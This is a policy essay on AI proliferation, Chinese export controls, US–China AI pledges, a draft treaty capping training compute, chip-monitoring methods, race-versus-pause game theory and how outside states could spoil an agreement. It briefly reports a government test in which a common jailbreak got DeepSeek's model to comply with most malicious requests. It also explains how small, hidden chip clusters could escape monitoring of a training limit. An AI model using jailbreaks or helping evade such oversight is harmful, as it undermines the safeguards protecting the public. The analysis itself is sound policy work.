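### Three kinds of proliferation

Proliferation can mean that a state runs a copy of somebody else's model, that a state learns to train a rival model, or that a non-state group misuses either kind of model. These need different remedies. Export controls on chips can slow a state that wants to train a model, but they do little to stop it from running one on a few dozen chips. They are also of little use against a group that rents computing time under a false name.

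The responses available to an excluded power contribute to them in different ways.

| Response | More states running strong models | More states able to train rivals | Misuse by non-state groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge by downloading Chinese models | Yes | Slightly, because engineers learn from adapting them | Adds almost nothing, since the models are already public |
| Side with Washington in return for chips | Yes, mainly through American services | Yes, if the state controls the chips | Little, unless thieves steal a model or criminals rent the chips |
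| Train a sovereign model and keep it private | Only the state that trains it | Yes | Little, unless thieves steal it |
| Train a sovereign model and publish it | Yes | Yes, because others can build on it | Only if it is better for attackers than existing public models |
| Spoil an agreement by publishing a model that others had agreed to withhold | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably more than any other response |

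India's use of Kimi or Qwen gives criminals no new capabilities, because Moonshot and Alibaba had already made the models available to everyone by publishing them. The models that India, the Emirates and Russia have published so far probably add little misuse either, because attackers can get better ones from China. Publishing a model from the $500 billion allied project would carry a much more serious risk, because that model would be close to the frontier.

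A state can still do harm with a copy of GLM-5.3. Its intelligence service has trained hackers, chosen targets and legal protection at home, so it can do more with the model than most gangs can. Russia can benefit from such a model without catching up with American laboratories.

### The case for publishing models

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing them makes countries more resilient. The June order supports this argument, since users of downloaded models lost nothing. But if thousands of organisations rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a way to manipulate one copy can try it on the others. A state therefore gets more protection from keeping two unrelated models than from keeping many copies of one.

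Supporters of open-weight models also argue that outsiders can examine them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did so in 2025, running DeepSeek's models on its own servers without needing the company's permission. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But testing can't fix copies already in use, and a model's parameters don't reveal what data the developer used.

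The remaining argument for publishing model weights is that it keeps a few American companies from controlling a technology everyone needs. It does give those companies' customers an alternative, which limits what the companies can charge. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of Chinese companies that answer to Beijing, so some of the power goes to another small group. The USCC fears that the United States will lose its influence over technical standards to China. India and the EU are still better off with two groups to choose from than with one.

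These arguments are convincing for models that add little to what attackers already have, but much less so for a model that finds serious flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Delaying the release of such a model would help more than trying to keep it secret permanently, which rivals would eventually defeat. The present gap already provides a delay by accident, but only organisations with access to the closed model can make full use of that delay. An institution that gets Mythos five months late has little time left before attackers have something similar.

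### Whether Beijing will keep releasing its best models

In July 2026 Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The controls would cover top-ranked models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

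The draft treats the ways of supplying a model abroad differently, as the ministry's answers to reporters explain.

| How a foreign user gets a restricted Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence needed |
| The developer publishes the parameters | Automatic licence, almost immediately |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
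| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's computers | Needs an export licence |
| The parameters are already public | Outside the controls |

Beijing would require a licence when a company installs a restricted model under a foreign customer's control, but not for the form of access that leaves foreign users most dependent on Chinese companies. Publishing a model would remain easy, but officials would learn of the release in advance and could later end automatic approval. They also promise easier terms for some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give membership a practical benefit it has lacked.

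China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. A strong general model can do some of both, so the controls could eventually apply to a successor to GLM-5.3. The ministry says its aims include keeping dangerous technology from non-state groups. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to Chinese worries about models like Mythos.

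For now, releases continue. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered to publish models and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to Chinese state television said companies could carry on "as usual". The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is letting releases continue while showing that it can stop them.

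China has a good reason to keep releasing open-weight models: it lacks the chips to serve the world from its own data centres, and foreigners who download the models run them on their own chips. But the better the models get at hacking, the more Beijing has to lose by giving them to its rivals. It will probably adopt what Baker McKenzie calls selective openness, publishing good-enough models and keeping back the best. Excluded powers would then have much the same complaint about Beijing as they now have about Washington.

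If China stopped publishing open-weight models, existing copies would keep working, and many offices would notice little at first. A government that relied on them for cyber defence would notice sooner. If closed models kept improving at the same rate, a four-month lead over those copies would grow to 16 months after a year.

Users could switch to an open-weight model from elsewhere, such as one of Mistral's models or Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes powerful American alternatives as "limited at best", though the administration wants more of them. The administration is also using procurement rules and the threat of blacklisting to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Governments that depend on Washington for chips may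 face similar pressure to give up Chinese models, and so lose that fallback before Beijing withdraws it.

They could also pool their purchasing power behind a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, an idea discussed in the Stanford FSI memo. The memo warns that Washington could break up such a group by offering its members separate deals. Most users would probably pay for an American or Chinese hosted service because that is easier, and they would then risk being cut off.

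## A verified US–China limit on AI training and the states outside it

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An agreement to keep dangerous models out of circulation therefore has to apply during training. Only the United States and China could start such an agreement, because they host most of the world's AI chips. Their presidents discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026, but neither produced a limit on training.

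### What Trump and Xi agreed

After President Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. The White House wrote "super intelligence" or "SI", President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the two texts describe the same thing. Trade officials had already held a first round as part of the two countries' trade consultations, alongside talks on tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

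The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

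| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | The same, with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September) | A communication channel | The same |
| Safety rules (November) | "Minimum guardrails", left undefined | Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
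| Military AI (November) | Humans take part in any military decision, and AI does not launch major military action by itself | Not mentioned |

The American and Chinese accounts match in September but differ in November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control, not that the two men agreed to it. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence and that both sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship. Neither report mentions guardrails or weapons. Beijing may have left out a point that it accepts, but nobody could hold China to a promise that only an American official has described.

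Very little of this can be checked. The two governments can test whether the incident channel works, as with any hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that hid an incident would probably break no rule. The channel could still be useful. If an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

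*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum might help in the same way.

The military pledge is harder to check. Bessent described its scope as "any military decisions" and also as "major military actions". Ships' guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles would break the first version but perhaps not the second. An outsider also can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or approved a hundred targets in a minute. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, also without inspections.

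A limit on training looks distant. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened its chip restrictions on China. The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

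### A draft treaty on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public plan for a verified limit. It came out in November 2025, about a year before these talks, and contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

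The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training operations | Rule in the draft treaty | Where some existing models would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Small research models |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run | Sarvam's 105B model (about 7 × 10^23 for its main run) |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), Falcon 180B (4 × 10^24), GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) |

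The ban applies to new training, so people could keep using existing models. The upper limit is still very strict, at a tenth of the level where the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

The parties would also have to register their chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, enough to train a small model, and about five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

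The rule on chips would affect many governments that never train AI models. A ministry that wanted to run its own copy of Kimi K3 would need at least 18 H100s to hold the model, so it would have to admit inspectors. Governments would keep the independence that open-weight models now offer only if they joined the agreement.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. The Council could admit other states that have significant power or special leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the Council can change the rules quickly. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have good claims to a seat because of their role in the chip supply chain. India and the United Arab Emirates would have weaker claims and might have to accept limits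 they had no vote on.

States would be worse off outside the agreement than in it. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The parties would deny chips and chip-making equipment to everyone else, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, they could disrupt the project. States that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

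The draft borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also offers peaceful technology to states that accept limits. Most states took the offer, and the treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty would fail with even one such exception, because a single superintelligence would endanger everyone.

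They acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose commercial secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The September incident channel could be one of those, though it would have to lead to much more.

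### How inspectors would find the chips and watch them

Inspectors would begin with a register of existing chips. Owners would have to declare their chips, and the parties would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use, satellite images, and reports from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. According to Scher and colleagues, voluntary declarations would not be enough because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

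Searching for large buildings by satellite finds only large projects. Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips need about 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI has trouble finding data centres smaller than roughly that. A developer that spread a training run of 10^24 operations over a year would need only about 35 Blackwell chips and 100 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket may use. Satellites would not pick that out, so enforcing the limit depends on paperwork, informers and inspections.

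New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. Inspectors at TSMC's factories in Taiwan could count the processors and record where each one went. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory could provide a second count, since each type of AI chip carries a known amount of memory. If they had delivered enough memory for a million chips but inspectors had counted only 800,000, the difference would need to be explained. China would need to open the factories that make Huawei's chips to similar checks.

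A registered chip can still do forbidden work, so inspectors also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly, while answering users' requests can be split among small groups of chips. Inspectors could measure the traffic between racks or limit the connections between them. For permitted training, Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep a record of the training. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether the results matched the snapshots.

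Chips might eventually report their own use through tamper-resistant hardware, which would reduce the need for inspectors to visit. These methods are at an early stage, and an owner could avoid some of them by refusing to update a chip's software. Inspectors would therefore need continuous physical access at first.

Lastly, the treaty would restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods on an approved list. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the scheme, because researchers can work on new methods at home.

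Each method requires something from states other than the two leaders.

| Method | What states that host chips must do | What states that make chips or their parts must do |
|---|---|---|
| Registering existing chips | Make owners declare them and search for undeclared ones | Hand over past sales records |
| Tracking new chips | Report arrivals, resales and scrapped chips | Let inspectors count production |
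| Monitoring use | Give inspectors continuous access to data centres | Build monitoring into new chips |
| Challenge inspections | Admit inspectors at short notice, perhaps to military sites | Admit them to factories |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Let researchers speak freely and protect them | Do the same for engineers |

The Gulf states might accept monitoring most easily, since G42 has already agreed to let American officials check who uses its computers. Emirati ministries and armed forces have made no such promise for the chips they can now buy without a licence. India is likely to resist inspections of military sites. EU officials already question AI developers, but member states control access to their own defence facilities. Russia may have too few chips to matter much now, though this would also make a small hidden cluster hard to notice.

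### How fast a fixed limit loses its force

The 35,000 Blackwell chips that Washington licensed for each of the two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, are enough for a very large training run. Nvidia's published speed for a B200, a standard Blackwell chip, is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. If the chips run at 40% of that speed, the cluster performs

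35,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.15 × 10^19 operations a second.

It would therefore need about 3.2 million seconds, or a little over five weeks, to reach 10^26 operations.

These licences are measured in GB300s, which are about 10% faster in 16-bit arithmetic than the chip figure used here and would shorten the run to 33 days. Some developers train mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, which can double the speed. The calculation also assumes that one network links all the chips, that the run succeeds the first time and that G42 or Humain has received everything its licence allows.

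A training run of 10^26 operations can be large enough to advance the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. So outsiders can't reliably tell from a finished model whether its developer kept to a limit, which is another reason to monitor the chips.

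Better methods then reduce the computation needed for the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, for two clusters that both run at 40% of peak speed.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | Time on 35,000 Blackwell chips | Time on 16 H100s |
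|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 5 weeks | 495 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 days | 83 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 day | 14 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4 hours | 2.3 years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 41 minutes | 5 months |

After a little over two and a half years, a developer could produce the same model without exceeding the draft treaty's upper limit. After four years, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring, sixteen H100s, could in theory produce it in five months, though it might not have enough memory to train such a model.

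Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold progress a year, under which the limit would last just over four years instead of two and a half. Even at that rate, they warn, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average hides. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, and another jump like that could come with little warning.

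The limit has become less restrictive since it was proposed. It was set slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. At the sixfold annual rate, 10^24 operations now achieve what would have taken 6 × 10^24 a year ago, so a developer could match either model without exceeding the limit.

This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions worked, efficiency would improve much more slowly than the table assumes, because researchers usually find better methods by running many experiments, and a cap on computing would leave them fewer to run. The table therefore shows the danger of a treaty that limits only training operations, and isn't a forecast for the full draft.

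### Why chips alone don't make a frontier model

The same caution applies to G42 and Humain. Five weeks is how long one successful run takes a team that already knows what to do. A developer first needs months of smaller experiments to choose the model's design and data, and a few laboratories keep many of the best methods secret. The sixfold estimate describes progress across the field, so a newcomer doesn't automatically gain it by waiting a year. After the main run, staff have to train the model to reason, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Even xAI and Meta, with far larger clusters than any in the Gulf, have struggled to keep up.

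These obstacles would shrink during a long pause. Engineers change jobs, methods leak, and open-weight models provide a starting point and training data. AI agents that can write code and plan experiments also do some of the work of the specialists a newcomer lacks. A state that could not build a frontier model in 2026 might build the equivalent of a 2026 model in 2029.

### What this means for a deal between two states

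Without a treaty, a state that repeats an old result two years late is still two years behind, because the United States and China keep advancing. If both froze their training, that state would catch up. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause alone to last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries to last probably a couple of years before someone else did. These are rough guesses, but they explain why the draft treaty requires global enforcement.

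Several excluded powers already have enough chips to quickly exceed the upper limit on training in a US–China agreement. The figures in the table are calculated assuming that the chips are linked in a single cluster and run at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| G42's 35,000 licensed Blackwell chips, once delivered | 9 hours | 5 weeks |
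| Mistral's 13,800 newer Nvidia chips, south of Paris | 22 hours | 3 months |
| Germany's JUPITER supercomputer | 29 hours | 4 months |
| The 4,096 H100s that India assigned to Sarvam | 7 days | 2 years |
| Yandex's and Sberbank's five older supercomputers, if linked | 18 days | 5 years |

Russia and India would be far below a limit of 10^26 operations for now, while a limit of 10^24 would cover all five. A stricter limit would require the United States and China to monitor more states. A looser one would be easier to negotiate, but it would let both countries continue much of what they do today, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have complied.

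The parties could lower the limit every year to keep pace with better methods. At the sixfold rate, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year, which would forbid a repeat of Sarvam's 105B model. The 16-chip rule would have to shrink to about three chips after one year and less than half a chip after two. India would then have to give up building models for its own languages while Americans continued to use Fable 5. An Indian government would be hard to persuade that this was fair unless the treaty guaranteed access to the better models.

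Washington and Beijing could apply the limit in some host countries that haven't signed it. The United States can make inspections a condition of chip licences or require American cloud companies to report what they run abroad, and China could do the same with Huawei. This would work best in countries where buyers still need licences, less well in India and most of the EU, where they don't, and hardly at all for chips that a state already owns.

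A two-party deal could therefore begin before other states joined, but it would soon have to include them. A reasonable first version would limit the largest training runs, which only a few sites can perform, while registering chips in other states. The two governments would have to set the date for the next stage in advance, because each year of delay would add chips to the register and make existing chips more capable.

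### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a pause say that it would be too risky for either leading state to stop while the other continued. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to show that this depends on how much the two states fear losing control of AI. In their model, each state chooses to race or pause, and can win safely, lose safely to its rival or suffer a catastrophe that ruins both.

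Four variables determine whether a state races or pauses. The first is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard. The second, *W*, measures how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 for no difference to 1 for winner takes all. The third, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The fourth is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence and whether anyone can. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none but makes a state less likely to win.

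In a simplified version of the trade-off, suppose the rival pauses. Let *q* be a state's chance of winning if it pauses too, and *r* its higher chance if it races. Racing brings an average gain of *W* × (*r* − *q*). But a win by racing has a 15% chance of being a catastrophe instead of a safe win, which brings an average loss of 0.15 × *r* × (1 + *C*). Pausing is the better choice if that loss is at least as large as the gain.

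For two equal rivals, *q* is 0.5. If racing alone guarantees victory (*r* = 1) and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), pausing is the better choice once *C* reaches about 2.3. A government would have to consider a catastrophe more than twice as bad as a safe victory is good, which is an easy condition to meet if catastrophe means extinction. The threshold falls to about 1.3 if losing is less painful (*W* = 0.7), and rises to 9 if *W* stays at 1 but the risk is 5% instead of 15%.

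If the rival races, then with the same numbers, a state that pauses is certain to lose and still faces the full 15% risk, because the rival's racing exposes both states to it. The state therefore does better to race, however high *C* is. Two states that both prefer a joint pause can end up racing because neither trusts the other to pause.

The full model has four possible outcomes, depending on the variables.

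| Roussel and colleagues' name | What the two states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe so much that racing offers no real gain |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Both prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
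| Preemption | Both race | Both fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe |

Verification helps most in the Trust case, where each state will pause if it can be sure that the other has paused. In the Subversion case, the laggard wants to race even when it knows the leader has paused, so inspectors would catch the violation but only penalties could prevent it. In the Preemption case, neither state would sign an agreement.

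It is unclear which case fits the United States and China. Preemption is most likely when rivals are close, and American and Chinese models are only months apart. But the United States is so far ahead in chips that it might be able to pause, which would tempt China to race, as in Subversion. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner of the race would gain a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither side can then count on winning a sprint.

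Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is rising, and cite open letters, expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Their model, however, depends on how the two governments see the risk. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" before the September summit, and the Chinese leadership criticised such warnings as fearmongering. Both have since softened their language, and Xi now speaks regularly of keeping AI under human control, but neither government has made any sacrifice to reduce the risk.

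The 15% figure is also open to doubt. It rests mainly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These answers don't yield an average of 15%, and they concern AI's effects in general, not the extra risk from racing. The choice between racing and pausing is also simpler than the one governments face, since they could slow some kinds of training and continue others.

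The most important assumption for the excluded powers is that the game has only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify it by the concentration of computing power and talent, which is reasonable for 2026 but becomes less so each year that the same result needs fewer chips. If a third state could reach superintelligence while the two leaders paused, both would still risk catastrophe and could also lose to the newcomer. Each would then need a higher *C* to justify pausing, even if it trusted the other completely.

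## How outside states could wreck an agreement or help it hold

A state outside a US–China agreement to limit AI training could shelter banned projects, veto enforcement, let controlled chips through or attack a data centre. It could also help Washington and Beijing verify each other's compliance.

### Stedman's types of spoiler

The word "spoiler" comes from research on civil wars. Stephen Stedman used it in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) for leaders and parties who believe a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. He had been an observer in Angola in 1992, when the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi lost an election and went back to war.

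Stedman divides spoilers by what they want and recommends a different remedy for each type. The last column applies his types to an AI agreement.

| Type | What it wants | Stedman's remedy | Possible counterpart in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Something specific, such as recognition or security | Inducement: grant the demand if it is acceptable | A state that would join in return for reliable access to the best models |
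| Greedy | As much as it can get at an acceptable risk | Socialisation: steady rewards for keeping the rules and penalties for breaking them | A state that accepts inspectors while it needs chips and evades them once it has enough |
| Total | Complete power, without compromise | Coercion, or going ahead without it | A state determined to build superintelligence first |

The types are hard to tell apart in advance, because a total spoiler has reason to pose as a limited one. Whether a spoiler has signed the agreement also matters. In a later chapter in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), Stedman separates inside spoilers, who have signed, from outside spoilers.

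Stedman's theory of spoilers only partly fits AI, because his spoilers use violence and few excluded powers would. INSS, an Israeli security institute, notes that opponents of a peace deal who can't use force may manipulate institutions, laws or the media instead. Most states would try something closer to that.

Stedman also found that a spoiler's success depends mainly on what the international "custodians" of a peace do. In a civil war, the custodians are usually outsiders, such as the UN or a great power. The United States and China would be both the main parties to an AI agreement and its custodians, so if one of them protected a spoiler, nobody could overrule it.

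A state could also wreck a limit without wanting it to fail. If India trained a larger successor to Sarvam's 105B model, it might exceed 10^24 operations only to improve the model's Hindi. Punishing India as a spoiler would then be a mistake, though the damage to the agreement could be the same as if India had intended it.

E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* contrasts Stedman's actor-based approach with one that explains spoilers by their circumstances, including what third parties do. Circumstances probably explain the excluded powers' behavior better. For example, G42 worked with Huawei until Washington made ending that work a condition of getting American chips.

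### Hosting training that others have banned

A developer barred from training a model at home could look for a country that allows it, as shipowners register vessels in Panama to escape stricter rules. The United Arab Emirates will soon have the means to host such a project. France has some of the means, while Russia has too few chips.

Rent alone would give a state little reason to host a training run. A run of 10^26 operations on 35,000 Blackwell chips takes about 31 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $5 an hour, the host would earn about $150 million, or 0.5% of what the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus costs, and would risk its future chip supply to do so. A copy of the finished model would be worth far more to a state that can't build its own, so the host would probably ask for a copy.

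States with enough chips to host a large training run mostly bought them from American companies and want more. If Washington wanted the limit to hold, it could threaten to stop deliveries. But it might prefer to ignore such runs. American companies will operate much of the Abu Dhabi campus, and Beijing would suspect them of doing there what they had promised not to do at home. Even a data centre that kept to the limit could damage trust if China could not inspect it.

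No training limit exists yet, so there are no violations to study. The closest evidence is that Chinese companies use foreign data centres to rent chips they can't buy at home, a practice Washington tried to restrict in November. This shows that developers go abroad when the rules at home tighten, but we can infer much less from it about whether a government would knowingly shelter a banned project.

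### Russia's veto in Geneva

A state can obstruct an agreement more easily when decisions need everyone's consent. Russia obstructed one such decision in November 2026, at a conference on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Most of the participating governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

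Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the opening day of the talks, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main proposal then became weaker.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
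| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

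At a UN arms conference on autonomous weapons, Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The final decision gives a group of experts two years to draft a text and leaves open whether the result will be binding. The Swiss chairman called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

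The conference is good evidence that Russia will use procedure to block rules it dislikes, but weaker evidence that Russia alone decided the result. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to Løvold, helped to weaken the text. It might have used its own veto if Russia had not.

In Stedman's terms, Russia acted as an inside spoiler, probably a limited one. It stayed in the talks and accepted a result that didn't bind it. It argued publicly that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. It also has a practical motive, since it has probably used a fully autonomous drone in Ukraine.

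Under a consensus rule, one state can block a text that all the others accept. If each of 128 states had a 99% chance of accepting a text, and they decided independently, the chance of all accepting it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. It would be 82% with 20 states and 98% with two. Real states don't decide independently, and several that oppose a text may stay quiet and let one object. The calculation still shows why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a small council make decisions.

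A deal between the United States and China would need only two signatures, so Russia couldn't block it the way it blocked new rules at Geneva. But it could use its veto on the UN Security Council to obstruct enforcement. In March 2024, it used that veto to end the work of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. For an AI agreement that relied on the UN to report violations, this precedent is more worrying than Geneva because Russia removed a check that already existed.

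States can also move a negotiation to another forum. They did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, without Russia, China or the United States, and Løvold thinks supporters of rules on AI weapons must now do the same. A mine ban saves lives even if some armies ignore it, but a limit on AI training may fail if a single capable developer stays out. Russia isn't yet a capable developer, so the United States and China could start without it.

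### Letting controlled goods through

The states that make the most important equipment, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, could supply violators but have little motive to, since they depend on American technology and already control their exports. Violators are more likely to get chips through a trading hub, where a company buys them legally and resells them. The hub's government may not know about these sales, or may make little effort to find out.

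There is more evidence for this form of obstruction than for the others. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Russia gets American electronics for its drones through third countries. These sales evade American controls, which China and Russia never accepted. Under a joint US–China limit, both countries would at least be trying to stop such sales.

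The nuclear trade shows that a few suppliers can spread nuclear technology to several states. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked in the Dutch uranium industry, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network used companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia, though neither government wanted to arm Libya. How much Pakistan's government knew is still disputed.

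When a government is merely careless, helping it with customs checks and shipping records would do more than coercion. Threats would make sense only if the government went on protecting the dealers. Even good checks would miss some sales, since a cluster just over the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold would fill little more than two ordinary servers.

### Sabotage as obstruction

Leicht lists sabotage among the desperate moves open to states left behind by AI. He also mentions withholding chipmaking machines, and regulation that cuts AI companies' revenue and so discourages investment. These two measures would slow the race and could even make a limit easier to accept, while sabotage is much more likely to start a conflict.

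Russia, Iran and many other states with capable armed forces or intelligence services can damage data centres in other countries. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in 2026, and Ukraine hit those of Sberbank and Yandex. These attacks show that large data centres are easy to damage. But the attacks were part of ordinary wars, and there is no public evidence that any government has attacked an AI project to stop it from reaching a dangerous capability.

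A spoiler state might instead want to end a pause between the United States and China, and it would only have to make the two countries suspect each other. For example, an unexplained failure at an American data centre could convince Washington that Beijing was cheating. The incident channel between the two governments would be useful in such a case.

### The theory of mutual assured AI malfunction

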